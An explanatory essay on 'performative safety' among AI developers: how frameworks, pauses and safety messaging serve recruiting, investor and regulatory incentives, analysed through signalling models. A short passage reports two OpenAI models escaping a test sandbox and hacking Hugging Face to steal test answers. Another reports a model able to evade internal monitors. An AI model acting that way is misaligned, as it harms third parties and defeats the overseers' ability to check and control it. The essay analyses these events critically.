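# Why AI companies and researchers signal safety without paying for it: commercial, recruiting and regulatory incentives

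## What performative safety is and who rewards it

Performative safety is conduct that makes an organisation look safe without most of the sacrifices that being safe requires. In artificial intelligence the term applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies publish policies on dangerous capabilities, test results and accounts of their safeguards. They have good reason to want readers to believe them, because a reputation for safety can help a company hire researchers, win contracts, raise money and influence legislation. Few of the recruits, customers, investors and legislators who respond to that reputation can check whether the company has earned it. Individual researchers face a similar but smaller temptation, since a grant or a publication may depend on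 whether a project counts as safety work.

### One framework, two readings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel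 attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on this policy, delaying some of its own work and using computing power for monitoring. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release, a hold on the largest planned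 training run, and monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical and judged the company's own safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

The same document looks different in light of an earlier dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required against a model that deceives its operators or sabotages their work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that those safeguards apply only when high cyber ability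 is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI also called its own wording ambiguous. The text partly supports each side. The words "in conjunction with" appear in OpenAI's table of thresholds, but in the column that describes the risk; the neighbouring column of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so the exemption rested on proxy tests and the judgement of its own staff.

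A harder case came in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Several outside experts said this looked like the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI did not say at the time whether it was, and in August it maintained that GPT-5.6 Sol, the one of the two models it had released, was only High. The head of the Midas Project himself pointed out that the phrase about exploits "of all severity levels" leaves room for argument. The two-week training pause that OpenAI later reported followed this break-in, and the company might well have ordered it without any framework.

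*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of the policy's wording, found that the policy requests certain evaluations but requires none, and leaves the chief executive free to release dangerous models. The text supports this. OpenAI's leadership may reject the advice of its internal safety group, and the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, as long as it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Even the promised halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. Yet in August the company accepted a delay that its leadership could have refused. The framework was the same in February and August, so a reader could not have told from it which conduct to expect.

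### Substance, signals and three things people confuse with pretence

Performative safety consists of signals with little substance behind them. A signal is an observable act or statement, such as publishing a framework, from which others infer a quality they cannot see directly. Substance is anything that reduces risk and requires a company to commit staff or computing power, accept delay, forgo revenue or give outsiders access. OpenAI's two-week pause in training was substance, and it also became a signal once the company announced it. A signal is more credible when a company that did not mean it would have to give up a lot to send it. The term "performative safety" does not presume an intent to deceive, because the staff who draft a policy may believe in it even when their employer gives them no budget to carry it out.

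Lying is narrower than performative safety. A company lies when it asserts something it knows to be false, and courts can deal with that. In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, Neely (2026) reports that eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT was, particularly for children. No court has yet tested the allegations. Much performative safety would survive such a suit, because a company can truthfully report that it has a safety team and a policy without mentioning that neither has ever changed a decision.

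Sincere safety work can fail, so a breach does not prove that a safeguard was for show. OpenAI had locked down the environment from which its models escaped in July, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw. But OpenAI later acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every training run in which models used tools. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of that gap was a reasonable allocation of effort and how much was cost-cutting.

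Companies also make some promises sincerely and then drop them when they become expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks grades nine developers, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a commentary from July 2026, attributes such retreats to investors. On its account, even a company founded out of concern for safety comes under pressure to maximise profit because it needs capital to stay at the frontier. If so, a company's sincerity when it makes a promise is a poor guide to whether it will keep it. A penalty for lying would not protect people who relied on such a promise, though they lose as much as they would have lost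 from a lie.

All frontier developers have some incentive to pretend to be committed to safety, but that incentive alone doesn't show that any particular firm has done so. Accusing a firm of pretending requires evidence about what it did.

The more common word for the practice is "safetywashing". Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed it that July on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", and the post opens with the example of a butterfly preserve on which the oil company Chevron reportedly spent little, while it spent many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected the problem to grow as AI alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) attracted more money and attention, because people would gain more by passing their projects off as alignment. One start-up had already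 described its plan to train models to operate every software interface in the world as the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter replied that people in AI ethics had been using the word in 2018, so Scholl probably popularized the word rather than invented it. A similar post, *Beware safety washing*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, brought the word into technical research by asking whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety. Calling something safetywashing usually implies bad faith, although Scholl acknowledged that some hoteliers who ask guests to reuse their towels sincerely care about water.

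### What the companies publish

Developers began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve had published one by December 2025. A system card is released with a model and describes how the developer tested it and what the tests found. A risk report gives the developer's overall judgement of how much danger its models pose with the safeguards in place. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how a worry about some capability moves between these documents, passing through thresholds, tests, internal review and "selective disclosure" before the public reads about it.

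Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Several developers now have two frameworks. According to TensorFeed, a trade site, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept their older policy, which they can revise whenever they like.

### Why safety is hard to observe

Catastrophes are rare even for careless developers, so a record without one is weak evidence that a company is careful. OpenAI's framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer has a 2% chance of causing such an event in any year and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. The careless developer will still get through five years without one about 90% of the time, and the careful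 developer 99%. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a company is careful should be only about 52% confident after five years without a catastrophe, even though a careless developer's annual risk is ten times higher.

There is also no agreed measure to use in place of the record. A comment on *Beware safety washing* argues that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to show that a company is doing it wrong. This overstates the point a little, because some commitments are specific enough to check, at least in principle. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding, by January 2027, as many weaknesses in its own defences against chemical and biological misuse as the participants in its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap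 Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

Outsiders mostly have to judge AI companies by what they publish, since the other evidence is inside the companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. These scores measure what companies have committed to on paper, and information about whether they keep those commitments usually comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI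 Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's own survey answer, and describes the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as "not clear". Eight months later, the institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure there that tied crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Both reports can be accurate if xAI had promised very little, since a framework with few commitments is easy to implement.

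System cards give readers more information, some of it unwelcome to the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, disclosed that the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. A company interested only in appearances would have been tempted to leave that out. Readers still cannot know what else OpenAI found. Outside assessors have only recently begun to work inside the companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced places for four organisations.

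Finally, most of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. A restaurant owner has a reason to prevent food poisoning because diners who get sick stop coming. But the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had no part in the test. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, which described the dangers to shareholders at great length but hardly mentioned the dangers to everyone else. Someone who will not bear the loss has less reason to pay for a thorough inspection and may accept the developer's reputation for safety instead.

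### The audiences

A reputation for safety is valuable to a developer because particular groups of people act on it. These groups differ in what they can offer the developer, how much of its work they can see, and how much more a serious failure would hurt them than anyone else.

| Audience | What it can give | What it can see | Would it bear the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates and staff | Scarce skill, and standing among other researchers | Candidates: publications and gossip. Staff: daily practice, often only in their own team | Mostly as members of the public; staff may also lose the value of their shares |
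| Corporate customers | Revenue | How the product behaves in their own use, system cards, contract terms | Yes for leaks and errors; for a catastrophe, little more than others |
| Governments as buyers | Large contracts and official approval | What they can test or demand as a condition of purchase | Partly, since they answer for public safety |
| Investors | Capital | Accounts, prospectuses, what executives tell them | Only up to the money they put in |
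| Legislators | Lighter rules, or rules that suit one company | Testimony, published frameworks, reports the law requires | Politically; the physical harm falls on constituents |
| Research funders | Grants, posts, computing power | Proposals, papers, benchmark results | Barely, beyond a wasted grant |

Staff have the best view of a company's safety work, and they also depend on the company for their pay. Governments have the strongest reason to care about a catastrophe, but the officials who buy software are seldom the ones who would have to deal with one. Research funders rely partly on the safety label itself. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on how to define the field, observes that a discipline's boundaries affect who counts as an expert, and more so once journals and funding bodies adopt them.

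Some of these audiences penalize real safety measures. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model. Investors may also be wary of such limits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the company's prospectus played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound like a normal business. That is one commentator's reading, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) found a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same filing. Still, it suggests that a developer may have reason to exaggerate its caution to the researchers it hopes to hire and understate it to investors.

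## When a safety signal can be believed

A developer can exaggerate its caution to recruits and play it down to investors because it gives up little by doing either. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up almost nothing by making it, and no more when it is false than when it is true. Cheap talk can still inform people if speaker and listener want the same outcome. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) starts from a game in which one player sees how a coin has landed and the other has to guess. Both win if the guess is right, so the first player has no reason to mislead, and even players without a common language will usually settle on one after enough rounds.

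A careless AI company gains as much as a careful one when customers or legislators believe it is careful, so both will say the same things. Rosenstock concludes that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. Something has to ensure that they reliably match ethical behaviour.

### Spence's job market

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an act can convey information that words cannot. In his model, an employer can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones ½, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

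A less productive applicant who got the education would end up with 2 − y*, which is worse than 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant would end up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. So if y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, and the employer finds that education does go with productivity, as it believed.

In Spence's example, education teaches nobody anything useful. It works as a signal only because productive people find it easier to get. Spence showed that if education were equally hard for everyone to get, employers could learn nothing from it, although everyone might still get it. Once employers treat applicants without a degree as unproductive, each applicant has a reason to get one, even when all the others have one too. The degree then remains a job requirement that serves no purpose.

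Separation can also be wasteful. Raising the education bar from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the productive applicants pay more without improving the sorting. If half the applicants are productive, everyone would be better off without the signal. An employer who could not tell applicants apart would pay them all 1.5, while even at a bar of 1.1 the productive ones keep only 1.45 after paying for their education.

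The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for safety is worth 100 to any developer, and that developers signal safety by giving outside testers access to a model before release. Each week of access costs a careful firm 10 and a careless firm 25, because testers find more problems in the careless firm's models for it to fix. The audience believes any firm that gives at least a certain number of weeks of access.

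| Weeks the audience requires | Careful firm's net gain | Careless firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 25 |
| 5 | 50 | −25 |
| 9 | 10 | −125 |
| 11 | −10 | −175 |

Both firms signal if the signal takes less than 4 weeks, and neither does if it takes more than 10. Between 4 and 10 weeks, only the careful firm signals, so the audience can believe the signal. To identify the careful firm while using up as little of its time as possible, the audience should ask for a signal that takes a little over 4 weeks.

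If the signal is a policy document instead of testers, and it costs either firm 1 to write, both will publish one. If half of all developers are careful, a reader who understands this will value each firm that publishes at about 50, the average. A developer that published nothing would look careless and get nothing, so every firm keeps paying 1 to keep its 50. This is one plausible reason why publishing a safety framework has become normal among frontier developers. Real frameworks differ, though, as the spread in Stelling and colleagues' scores showed. A careless company may find a specific promise harder to keep than a vague one, but that matters only if somebody notices when the company breaks it.

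### What checking adds

Spence deliberately left reputation out of *Job Market Signaling*, where applicants enter the market once or seldom and so have no record to protect. AI developers deal with the same customers and legislators year after year as they release models, and these audiences can stop believing a developer they catch pretending. Because of that risk, even a document that took little effort to produce can be informative.

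Let c be what a firm would have to pay for substance. It can pay, or it can pretend. Either way it starts with the benefit B of a reputation for safety. An outside checker catches a pretender with probability p, and the pretender then loses B and pays a penalty F. The two choices are worth, on average:

- paying for substance: B − c
- pretending: (1 − p)B − pF, which equals B − p(B + F)

Pretending therefore pays when c is greater than p(B + F), that is, when substance costs more than the pretender expects to lose.

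If B = 100, F = 50 and c = 30, the firm pretends when the chance of detection is below 30/150, or 0.2. If competition then raises c to 90, the threshold rises to 0.6. A checker who catches 40% of pretenders is then no longer good enough, even though neither the checker nor the firm's character has changed.

Competition does seem to raise c in this way, because much of what a lab gives up for substance is time. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who explained that a new model falls behind the frontier within a few months and its profit margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the period in which a lab can recover its costs. Ball was writing about government limits on access to new models, but a company that delays its own release loses the same weeks.

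Larger penalties can make up for weak detection. If checkers catch one pretender in twenty, the penalty F has to be 500 to keep the firm honest when substance costs 30, and 1,700 when it costs 90. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so raising F beyond that amount does not deter it further.

A checker may also mistake an honest firm's failed safeguard for pretence. If this happens with probability q, the condition becomes c > (p − q)(B + F). If the checker in the first example falsely accuses 10% of honest firms, it has to catch 30% of pretenders rather than 20%.

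If c, the cost of real safety work, rises above 100, it exceeds what the reputation is worth, so the firm chooses between pretending and making no claim. A checker who catches more than two thirds of pretenders will stop the firm from pretending, but the firm will then make no claim rather than become safer.

### Selective truth

Firms can also mislead people without saying anything false. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as publicising good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. They cite a voluntary American greenhouse gas reporting programme that let companies report on single projects. Between 1995 and 2003, participating electric utilities reported reductions although their total emissions rose, while utilities outside the programme reduced their emissions.

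In their model, a firm has two activities, each of which succeeds with probability r and otherwise fails. The manager learns each result in time with probability θ, and may withhold it but not lie about it. If the firm announces one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If the firm is hiding a failure, the activist finds it with probability α and inflicts a penalty P. The most the firm can gain from hiding a failure is the difference in value between a success and a failure, u − d, so greenwashing stops once αP reaches that amount. The checking threshold above also sets an expected penalty against the gain from pretending, but there the gain comes from skipping the work rather than from hiding a result.

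The threat of an audit can stop greenwash without the public learning more. A manager who knows of one success and one failure can respond to the threat by disclosing both or neither. Firms with a poor reputation disclose both, because the public expected the failure but not the success. Firms with a good reputation disclose neither, because the success would add little and the failure would hurt. Under a strong threat of audit, such a firm stays silent if its probability of success, r, is above 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the probability that the manager learns a result in time. If managers learn of half their results in time, firms with more than a two-in-three chance of success stay silent. If they learn of nine tenths, only firms with a chance above about 91% do.

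Lyon and Maxwell have some evidence for the part of this prediction about disclosure. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to the environment. Evidence for the part about silence is thinner and is mostly interviews in which managers said they feared that talking about good deeds would look self-serving.

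θ is the part of the model that bears most on AI. When outsiders know that a firm monitors itself closely, they read its silence as bad news, so full disclosure becomes the better choice. A firm in the model therefore has no incentive to install good monitoring, and Lyon and Maxwell suggest that public policy may have to push firms into it. Similarly, a developer that runs few tests for dangerous capabilities has few results to hide and can truthfully say that it found nothing. Audits of what developers publish would work better alongside a requirement to test.

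### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for CSET, Georgetown University's security and technology research centre, examines how governments and companies could make their intentions about AI credible. It uses four types of cost from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by the political scientist Quek (2020), who derived them from whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next.

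| Type | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only by breaking its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification, such as tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
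| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can recover some of the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down. Strictly, that describes only commitments that tie the sender's hands. It leaves out spending such as building a testing facility, because the company has spent the money whether or not it ever listens to the testers.

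Sunk costs are a weak guide to what a company will do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why in a different setting, where the United States wants to assure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains at least as much as a restrained one from winning its rivals' trust, because trust gives it time to build the power it means to use. It will therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained state would pay. The argument is weaker for companies, since customers and courts can punish a company that breaks its word, whereas a state with overwhelming power might have nothing left to fear. But a developer that planned to drop its safeguards after winning a large contract would have the same reason to spend freely on safety beforehand.

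Tying hands avoids this problem because only a sender who backs down is penalized. It works only if an audience notices and cares, meaning that p and F are high enough. It also depends on how the commitment is drafted, because a company that uses an exception it announced in advance, such as the clause about rivals in OpenAI's framework, has not clearly broken its word.

Observers can watch whether a sender keeps paying installment costs. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. The sender may stop paying, however, and Quek notes that such signals may need a binding commitment to support them. A safety team's budget is also an installment cost, so announcing five years of funding is a weaker signal than actually providing it.

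Reducible costs come closest to Spence's condition, because a sincere sender gets more of the money back than an insincere one. Patell and Guest describe an escrow arrangement in which a state forfeits assets if it breaks its promise and recovers them if it keeps it. Similarly, an AI developer could deposit $100 with a third party, to be returned if an auditor confirms that the developer followed its own framework. A careful firm that expects to pass 95% of the time would expect to lose $5 on average, while a careless firm that expects to pass half the time would expect to lose $50. Patell and Guest consider such mechanisms promising but note that they have hardly any precedent.

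Quek also tested the four types in experiments on international threats. All four made a threat more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. The experiments measured whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to believe it.

### The first Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the scheme to two releases in early 2023. OpenAI published a system card with its model GPT-4 that March. Researchers received it well, but the three authors judged that it had done less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among competitors. Google, for example, created a fast-track "green lane" to release products sooner. The case fits Rosenstock's observation that a company cannot choose which of its actions others treat as signals. CSET's *Summary of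 Decoding Intentions* also warns that some signals are unintentional.

"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back until another company had released something similarly capable. The paper argued that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up possible revenue. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, which made the comparison awkward for the company.

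The authors classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, but the label fits loosely. In Quek's pure form, the sender must pay installment costs whatever it does, whereas Anthropic could stop losing revenue at any time by releasing the model, as it did in March 2023. Outsiders could reasonably credit it only for the revenue it had already forgone, and the delay did not commit it to waiting the next time. Anthropic did later withhold a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts.

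In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the company had feared starting an arms race, and that the delay had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost it the lead in consumer AI. He estimated that the world had probably gained a few months, according to NDTV's report of the interview. Amodei was describing a decision that reflects well on his company, and he was judging its cost in hindsight. Anthropic cannot have been sure in mid-2022 how large the market would be, and even OpenAI later presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview. A signal is evidence of what the sender was prepared to lose when it acted, which may have been much less than it did lose.

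People also disagreed over how restrained the company had been. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, made the company's case for working at the frontier while warning of the dangers. It said that Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems was smaller. A commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the statement, took this to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of those systems. The same commenter had recently heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front without leading, to avoid speeding up the race.

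Other critics questioned whether the delay had slowed anything. One suspected, with only about 30% confidence, that people at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and built ChatGPT partly in response. A defender replied that OpenAI, not Anthropic, had chosen to release a product and set off the public excitement. Both could be right, since Anthropic may have given up real money and still spurred its rivals on by building the model. Its sincerity should be judged by the money it gave up, but that hardly helps in judging whether the world became safer, and the evidence on the race is too thin to settle that question.

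### Commitment, competence and money

Even a signal that only a sincere company would send doesn't show that the company is good at safety. In Spence's model, an employer learns how productive a worker is some time after hiring, and can then correct a mistaken belief about what education indicates. People who rely on a developer's precautions against catastrophe may not learn that the precautions are inadequate until they fail. A pause or a large safety budget is evidence that a company is willing to give up money for safety, but somebody has to test the safeguards to find out whether they work.

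A sincere company can also change. Patell and Guest point out that signalling models usually treat the sender's intentions as fixed, whereas governments get new leaders and leaders change their minds. The same happens in companies, and the reward for breaking a promise may grow faster than the penalty. Suppose a developer would lose 80 units of reputation by abandoning a pledge to pause. The pledge is believable while the model it would hold back is worth 50 units, but not once the next model is worth 500, even if the same people are in charge and were sincere when they made it. Several developers have already weakened such pledges.

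Differences in wealth can also make a costly signal unreliable. In the example of outside testers, a careless firm gave up at 4 weeks because each week cost it 25 and a reputation for safety was worth only 100. A much larger careless firm, with more contracts at stake, might value the same reputation at 300 and accept up to 12 weeks at the same weekly cost. A small careful firm, at 10 a week for a reputation worth 100, drops out at 10 weeks, so no number of weeks admits it and keeps out the large careless one. An audience that keeps demanding more expensive proof may hear only from the companies that can afford it. Rosenstock raises a related worry, that signals expensive enough to mean something may be incompatible with competitive success.

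## Safety reputation in the competition for researchers

AI researchers can judge a developer's safety work better than most outsiders can, and developers need them badly. Nolan (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that relatively few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026, and only some of them have that experience. Those who do can often choose among several employers. If some of them care about safety, a company they believe is careful can hire them for less, or win them when a rival offers the same pay.

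### What a reputation saves in pay

Suppose a researcher would give up $100,000 a year to work for a careful company. A company the researcher considers careless offers $1 million a year. A second company, which the researcher thinks is 80% likely to be careful, can hire the researcher for anything above $920,000. This saving of up to $80,000 a year depends on the researcher's belief, so a careless company that inspired the same belief would save just as much.

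A reputation for safety saves a company less on each employee's pay as the company grows. A laboratory of 50 people can choose to hire only those who care most about safety. A company that needs thousands also has to hire people who wouldn't accept lower pay for it, and it must pay them the market rate. Their more committed colleagues will eventually find out and ask for the same.

A compensating differential is a pay cut that people accept in return for something they like about a job. It is hard to measure because the best workers tend to get both higher pay and better conditions. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the several job offers that each biologist had received before accepting one. Firms that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered lower salaries, a finding that depends critically on comparing offers to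 the same person. The working-paper version put the average discount at 25% for firms that allowed publication.

Stern's model also gives a reason why publishing might raise pay. A firm whose scientists publish may hear of useful discoveries sooner, and the scientists can bargain for a share of the extra profit. Their pay is lower only if they value publishing more than that share. Similarly, if careful development also produced better products, a careful company might pay its researchers more than a careless one, and a simple comparison of salaries would hide the discount they accepted to work there.

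### When the employer only has a message

A scientist finds out soon after starting work whether the employer allows publication. Claims about safety are more like those in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016), which reports two experiments where workers had to take the employer's word about its good deeds or intentions.

The first experiment took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very short tasks for small payments. Burbano asked 434 workers for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. A random draw then set the payment, and only workers who had said they would accept that amount could do the task, so nobody gained by overstating their price. Workers who had first read about the employer's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the 15.8 cents asked by those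 who had read nothing, but the difference was only marginally significant. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and with it they gave up most of that premium.

The second experiment used a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers. Some of the 79 applicants read a message saying that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. The message mentioned no programme or spending. Applicants who read it bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among the others. The gap fell to around $30 once Burbano adjusted for differences between applicants and dropped the most extreme bids. The message ended with the hope that applicants would "support us in our efforts", which some may have taken as a request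 for a lower price. Even allowing for that, the start-up seems to have obtained a discount with a statement that cost it nothing.

Burbano's workers may have asked for less pay partly out of self-interest. In the first experiment, those who took the charitable giving as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for about 3 cents less than those who did not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a researcher with no interest in AI risk might still prefer a company with a reputation for safety, expecting it to keep its promises to staff as well.

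Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applied for a job rather than how much pay applicants asked for. They set up a real data-entry firm and advertised in 12 American cities. About 1,100 people asked for details and received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour, chosen at random. A random subset of the emails also included four sentences explaining that the firm worked for charitable clients at cost.

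| Share who applied | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra sentences | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| With the extra sentences | 38.2% | 49.4% |

On average, the four-sentence message raised applications by 24%, and the extra $4 an hour raised them by 32%. If applications rise fairly steadily with pay, the message had about the same effect as an extra $3 an hour. It may also have attracted better workers. Hedblom and his co-authors hired 170 of the applicants and estimated that those recruited with the message spent about 15% less time on each item and were slightly more accurate. The message was true, but applicants could not easily have checked it.

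These were short jobs at low or ordinary pay. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) studied the Swedish private sector from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 industries seemed. They then compared men in the same occupation with similar education and similar scores on military service tests. Men in the fifth of industries rated most sustainable earned about 8% less, and estimates from different samples and methods mostly ranged from 5% to 10%. Those industries might have other attractions, but neither shorter hours nor faster wage growth explained the gap.

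Krueger and his co-authors also found that firms paid higher wages in years when they received bad publicity about their environmental, social or governance records. If the same holds in AI, a safety scandal would raise a developer's wage bill, which gives the developer a reason to prevent accidents but also to conceal them.

These workers are in a very different position from an AI researcher choosing between offers worth millions. AI researchers often have former colleagues at the companies that want to hire them, so they should be harder to fool than an applicant on Elance. They are also rich enough to turn down money to work for an employer they approve of. The studies make it plausible that a safety reputation reduces what a developer has to pay, and Burbano's second experiment makes it plausible that words alone can achieve part of that reduction. None of the studies measures the effect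 for AI. That would require comparing competing offers to the same AI researchers, as Stern did for biologists, and the companies keep those offers private.

### What rivals copy

Dario Amodei believes that competition for researchers improves the whole industry. He calls this a race to the top, meaning that one company's responsible practices push its rivals to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become "much more interested in X".

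He made a stronger claim at a conference in 2024, saying that a rival gets "really sick of it" after hearing this five times, and soon has "a team that's doing the same thing" (quoted in Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*).

A rival that keeps losing candidates can try to stop the losses by copying whatever the next candidate will look at. Suppose the lost candidates are worth $20 million a year to the rival. Adopting the safety practice properly would cost $30 million, while a small team with "safety" in its name would cost $2 million. The rival will set up the small team if candidates believe in it. If the real practice cost only $10 million, the rival might well adopt it, because candidates with friends at the company would probably see through an imitation before long.

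Some safety practices are hard to fake. To be known for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, a company has to publish results that specialists respect, which takes good researchers and computing power. Candidates can read the papers before they accept an offer, but they cannot easily find out whether a safety team has ever delayed a release. Amodei's mechanism should therefore spread research programmes more effectively than restraint.

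Published safety frameworks fit this pattern. Most of the large developers now have one, but Stelling and her colleagues found large differences in what the frameworks commit developers to. Hiring may have had little to do with why companies published them, though, because those that signed up at the Seoul summit had promised governments they would.

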